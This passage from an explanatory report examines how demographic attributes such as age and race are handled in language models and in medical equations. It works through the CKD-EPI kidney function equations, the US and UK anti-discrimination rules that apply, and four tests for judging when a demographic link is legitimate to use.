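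They also examined the neurons of seven open models. They supplied the label "equal" or "different" and compared the results to find the neurons that responded most to each label. Without a label, the neurons for equal treatment were more active in over 70% of situations in six of the seven models. Disabling the neurons for different treatment reduced difference awareness by 17% on average, which suggests that these neurons contribute to the answers.

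The improvement in scores is weaker evidence than it appears, because the difference awareness score excludes questions on which groups should be treated alike. A model that always distinguishes between groups can therefore score perfectly. Half the situations called for different treatment, but Llama-3 8B chose the "different treatment" label at least 98.9% of the time in every set. GPT-5.6-Luna chose it for 97% of the questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut remains but has moved to the first step. In two of the four sets, giving a model the wrong label made little difference to its final answers.

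The study left out the factual questions because a model might get one wrong only because it did not know the fact. The results therefore do not show whether newer models still withhold facts when told to be fair. The researchers also limited each answer to a single token (a word or part of a word), so the models could not reason step by step the way current models often do.

### Age and medical knowledge

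Language models may represent age in ways that a simple edit would miss. In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) gave five open models prompts about people aged 1 to 100 and plotted the models' internal values in two dimensions. In many layers, the points followed a curve instead of a straight line. In one layer of Llama-3.3 70B, they jumped between the ages of 17 and 18, as if the model separated children from adults. The plotting method can bend straight lines, so it may explain some of the curvature. Most of the models also had at least one layer in which age was close to linear.

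If the curvature is real, linear erasure will leave information about age behind. Suppose a model stores the number (age − 50.5)², and ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100. This number has no covariance with age, so linear erasure of age does not require changing it. But it still distinguishes both a 5-year-old and a 96-year-old from a 50-year-old.

Marinescu and colleagues did not remove age from any model, and none of the other studies erased age from a language model and then measured its medical knowledge. The difference-awareness benchmark does not cover medical differences. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on education, sex and common facts, which show that erasing an attribute can damage a model's knowledge but not how large the damage would be for age.

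The results also come mostly from models smaller or older than today's best. None of the studies removed demographic information from a model with more than 27 billion weights. The weights of leading commercial models are not public, so outside researchers can test instructions on them but cannot edit their internal values. A larger model might separate facts from stereotypes more cleanly.

Researchers could test this directly by erasing age from a current model and then asking it for a child's drug dose, an older patient's fracture risk and the likely causes of the same symptom at 20 and at 80. They would also ask it hiring questions in which age should make no difference. They would need to score the two kinds of question separately, because an average could hide a loss of medical knowledge behind better answers about hiring.

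## Who decides which links are legitimate, and on what evidence?

To test whether an edited model has kept its legitimate knowledge about age, someone must first decide which knowledge is legitimate. That depends on a factual question, whether age causes what the model predicts, and a moral one, whether it is fair to act on the link. Under path-specific fairness, people outside the model answer both questions.

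A real link can be unfair to use. Having children reduces many women's incomes, but the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders to use statistics about childbearing to predict a fall in income. A link can also be fair to use even though injustice created it. If a disease is more common in one group only because its members received worse care, doctors should still look for it in that group.

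### Three explanations for the same records

Suppose the clinic's records list 40 of the 100 older patients and 10 of the 100 younger ones as sick. At least three things could explain the difference.

| Explanation | Older patients truly sick | Younger patients truly sick | Reason for the recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 40 | 10 | Ageing makes the disease four times as common |
| Unequal care | 40 | 10 | With better preventive care, only 20 older patients would be sick |
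| Biased diagnosis | 40 | 20 | Doctors miss half of the sick younger patients |

Each explanation calls for a different response. If biology explains the gap, a model can use age to estimate risk. If unequal care explains part of it, the estimates are still accurate, but a hospital that treats them as normal for old age may overlook preventable disease. If doctors miss disease in younger patients, a model trained on the records will repeat the mistake.

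We cannot tell from the records which of these explanations is right. Suppose that a share *π* of a group is sick and that doctors diagnose a share *d* of its sick patients. If no healthy patient gets a diagnosis, the recorded rate is *r* = *πd*. The records give only *r*, so any true rate from *r* up to 100% fits, and more records of the same kind don't narrow the range. Even if we knew *π*, we still wouldn't know how much of the sickness comes from poor care.

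An analyst may draw an arrow from age to disease, but data labelled with diagnoses can only measure the link between age and diagnosis. This limits every method that depends on a causal graph. Jones and colleagues' distinction between prevalence and annotation is useful only if someone has evidence beyond the labels.

### The kidney equation

Kidney medicine has such evidence. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Doctors can measure GFR directly by infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly the kidneys clear it, but they usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Earlier studies found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Two widely used equations therefore raised the estimate for Black patients, one by 21.2% and the other by 15.9%, according to *Systematic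 review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

The second of those equations came in 2009 from a research consortium called CKD-EPI. In 2021 the consortium published a new version that dropped race and kept age and sex. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it as

eGFR = 142 × min(*S*/*κ*, 1)^*α* × max(*S*/*κ*, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female).

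Here *S* is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, *κ* is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and *α* is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The result is in millilitres per minute, adjusted to a standard body size.

Take two men, aged 30 and 70, who both have a creatinine level of 1.4:

1. *S*/*κ* is 1.4/0.9 = 1.556. This is above 1, so the "min" term equals 1 and the "max" term is 1.556^(−1.2) = 0.588.
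2. Before the age term, both men have an estimate of 142 × 0.588 = 83.6.
3. The age term is 0.9938^30 = 0.830 for the younger man and 0.9938^70 = 0.647 for the older one.
4. Their estimates are therefore 69 and 54.

For the same blood result, the estimate of kidney function is 22% lower for a man 40 years older, a larger adjustment than the 2009 equation made for race. An estimate below 60 can lead to a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, so the same result may lead to a diagnosis only for the older man.

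The equation has an age term partly because muscle produces creatinine and older people tend to have less muscle, so the same creatinine level suggests weaker kidneys in an older person. But the consortium fitted the equation by regression, so the term can also reflect how much less older people's kidneys filter on average. In that respect it works like the age prior in the faint-shadow example. The fitted number doesn't show how much of it comes from each source.

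### What removing race changed

The consortium compared several equations with direct measurements from 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. Cystatin C, in the last row, is another substance that the kidneys filter from the blood.

| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR (Black, others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1%, 89.5% |
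| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4%, 89.5% |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2%, 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5%, 90.8% |

Some hospitals had deleted the race term, which gave Black patients the same estimate as everybody else. Refitting the equation without race split the resulting error between the groups, but the gap between them was 7.6 either way, compared with 3.2 for the equation that used race. The split depends on who took part in the studies, so including more Black participants in the data used for fitting would have shifted error towards the other group.

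The consortium projected that the refitted equation would raise the share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, or about 620,000 more people. Among other adults, the share would fall from 11.7% to 10.3%, or about 3.15 million fewer people. A lower estimate of kidney function can bring earlier treatment, and *Performance of Nuclear Magnetic Resonance-Based Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* cites studies in which race-free equations helped Black patients qualify for transplant waiting lists. It can also lead to overdiagnosis and keep patients from getting drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Other adults, whose estimates would rise, face the risks of missed disease and unsafe drugs.

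In the United States, two professional bodies, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, made the decision through a joint task force. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* describes how the task force considered 26 approaches over ten months and heard from patients, clinicians, trainees and community members. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists its six criteria, which included the consequences for care and "patient centeredness" as well as accuracy. The task force recommended that every American laboratory adopt the 2021 equation immediately.

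By contrast, *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of laboratory specialists still supports the 2009 equation but without the values for Black patients, on the grounds that fewer Black people live in Europe. In the consortium's comparison of the three creatinine equations, that version had the smallest median error for non-Black participants and the largest for Black participants.

### Why race went and age stayed

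The usual reason for treating age and race differently is that age is biological, while race is a social and political category with shifting definitions. Part of this argument is strong. Everyone's age can be calculated from a birth date, but the 2009 equation had only two racial categories, so a man with one Black parent could get either of two estimates that differed by 16%. Critics of racial counterfactuals also doubt that race is a single trait that a model could vary.

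But a social category can still be associated with differences in people's bodies, for example through diet or living conditions. The error of 7.1 after hospitals deleted the race term shows that some such association existed in these data, whatever its cause. *Kidney function estimation equations* also criticizes the 2009 equation's treatment of age, objecting that it oversimplifies by assuming that creatinine and GFR have the same relationship from age 18 onwards.

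The strongest dissent, *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023), argues that critics overlooked how the race term led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function. This is close to the fourth view's standard, that a model should treat people with the same true outcome alike. Removing race made the equation less fair by that standard.

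The consortium's comparison partly supports this argument, since the gap between the groups more than doubled. It also shows that the old equation did not treat them quite equally, because it overestimated kidney function more in Black participants, which could delay their care. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis, well above the consortium's net figure of 3.15 million. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both projections are large. Someone who thinks missed disease in Black patients is the more urgent problem, given their higher rate of kidney failure, could accept the larger gap but would have to defend the harm to other patients.

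### Where the law draws the line

Section 13 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, *Direct discrimination*, forbids treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or age. It makes a general exception only for age, and whoever relies on age must show that the treatment is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

Tribunals can require strong evidence to justify an age-based policy. HelpAge International describes a university that defended its compulsory retirement age with five aims. An employment tribunal accepted four of them, including fairness between generations, but the university lost because it had no evidence that the policy was extremely effective. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *Direct discrimination*, an employer's own business reasons can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages an age group, but not direct age discrimination.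 The University of Cambridge's *Age* adds that a medical school would probably break the law by excluding all applicants over 40.

American credit law settles more of the question in advance. Regulation B, which contains the rule on childbearing, allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age to predict repayment, but not to count it against applicants aged 62 or older. A loan officer who decides case by case may consider age only to interpret other facts, such as whether income will last until the loan is repaid. Lenders generally may not consider race or sex. A lender that used each applicant's race to cancel its effect, as the counterfactually fair car insurer does, would therefore risk violating Regulation B.

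A model may still store a proxy for race when race is not an input. Regulation B now covers such a proxy only if someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage a group. Husch Blackwell (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted this change after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and that it took effect on 21 July 2026.

Health care has no comparable list of permitted uses. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Under the rule on decision tools (eCFR), hospitals and other covered providers must not discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure a protected attribute and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. An X-ray model that infers age from the image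 might be missed because age is not one of its inputs, but the general ban would still apply.

The provider therefore has to judge which uses are legitimate, with little guidance. Mintz (2024) reports one example from the regulator of a hospital replacing a race-adjusted kidney equation with the version that omits race. DLA Piper (2024) observes that the regulator seems to allow age as an input but does not openly discuss whether race could be clinically relevant. The firm warns that this may encourage algorithms that look neutral but are more biased.

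These duties remain in force. They began on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

In July 2026 HHS, the American health department, ended liability for unintended racial disparities under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, though it will still treat disparities as possible evidence of intent. This may weaken the Section 1557 rule's protection against racial bias, because the rule takes its specific prohibitions on race discrimination from the Title VI regulations. An audit that finds unequal error rates by race may therefore carry less legal weight. The rule takes its specific prohibitions on age discrimination from separate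 regulations, so protection against age bias has probably not changed.

### Four tests of legitimacy

Behind these rules lie at least four ideas of what makes a link legitimate.

| A link is legitimate if... | Age and disease | Age and hiring | Race and kidney function |
|---|---|---|---|
| a biological mechanism explains it | Mostly passes | Passes for a few abilities | No established mechanism |
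| using it benefits the affected group | Passes for most older patients | Usually fails | Depends on the patient |
| no less discriminatory method works as well | Passes until a direct test exists | Usually fails | Fails where cystatin C is available |
| the people affected consent | Plausible | Unlikely | Disputed |

Looking for a biological mechanism can help establish whether a link exists, but not whether using it is morally acceptable. Eyesight and strength do decline with age, but an employer who needs them can test each applicant. Even a clear mechanism may not be enough to make a link legitimate, as with the childbearing rule, and a link may be legitimate without a biological mechanism, as in the example of unequal care.

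Asking whether a link benefits the affected group is closer to what people care about. Regulation B applies a version of this test by letting age count in favour of applicants over 62 but never against them. But members of a group can have opposing interests. A lower estimate of kidney function may help a Black patient who needs a transplant, while another may lose access to a useful drug. Using age as a prior can also help doctors find more disease in older patients while missing some sick younger ones, so the affected group has to include everyone whose result changes.

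Necessity is the most practical test because it requires comparing alternatives. The 2021 equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C omits race, yet it came within 30% of the measured value more often in both groups than the 2009 creatinine equation that used race. This undermines the claim that accurate estimates need race. But *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that cystatin C tests are relatively expensive and not widely available, so race could still be hard to replace in some hospitals. The necessity test also requires an aim that people already accept. An employer may need to use age to achieve a younger workforce, but that doesn't make the aim legitimate.

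Consent respects people's own view of how others may classify them. It is easier to justify for age because most people will be both young and old, so someone could accept a rule that raises suspicion of disease in old age as part of a fair bargain over a lifetime. This argument works less well for hiring, since a person rejected at 60 cannot go back and benefit at 30, and it fails for race, which does not change with age. Consultation is weaker than consent. The kidney task force heard testimony, but a few witnesses cannot consent for millions of patients, and the CFPB went ahead despite mostly hostile comments.

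No single test gives acceptable answers in all three cases. For diagnosis, it is best to start with necessity and then check who gains and who loses. Hiring needs a stronger presumption against using age, because the employer's gain does not compensate the rejected applicant.

### Evidence that could shift a disagreement

Better measures of the outcome can expose biased diagnosis. The clinic could randomly choose 40 of the 90 younger patients its records list as healthy and give them a definitive test. If doctors had missed half of the sick younger patients, 10 of those 90 would be sick and the test should find about four of them, whereas it would find none if the records were right. The test would not show whether biology or unequal care made the older patients sick, because 40 of them are truly sick under both explanations. To find that out, the clinic would need to compare older patients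 who had received different care, while allowing for other differences between them.

A direct biomarker can make the attribute less necessary. The race-free equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C had a gap of 3.0 between Black and other participants, close to the 3.2 gap of the old creatinine equation, which included race. A hospital that can afford the second blood test can therefore answer much of Williams's objection without restoring race. Age is harder to replace. The consortium's equation for cystatin C alone, which never used race, still multiplies the estimate by 0.9962 for each year of age. Over 40 years, that lowers the estimate by 14%, compared with 22% for the creatinine equation.

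Where neither kind of evidence is available, sensitivity analysis can show how wrong a causal graph would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose someone claims that ageing has no effect on the clinic's disease and that the recorded rates of 40% and 10% come entirely from bias:

- If biased diagnosis were the only cause, doctors would have to miss three quarters of the sick younger patients, whose true rate would then be 40%.
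- If unequal care were the only cause and affected half of the older patients, it would have to multiply their risk by seven. Their rate would be 70%, the other half's would be 10%, and the average would be 40%.
- If both operated, doctors would need to miss only half of the sick younger patients, and poor care would need only to triple the risk for half of the older ones. The true rate would then be 20% among younger patients and among older patients with good care.

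Either bias alone would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap, but two smaller biases together could explain it. An analyst who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that ageing must be a cause.
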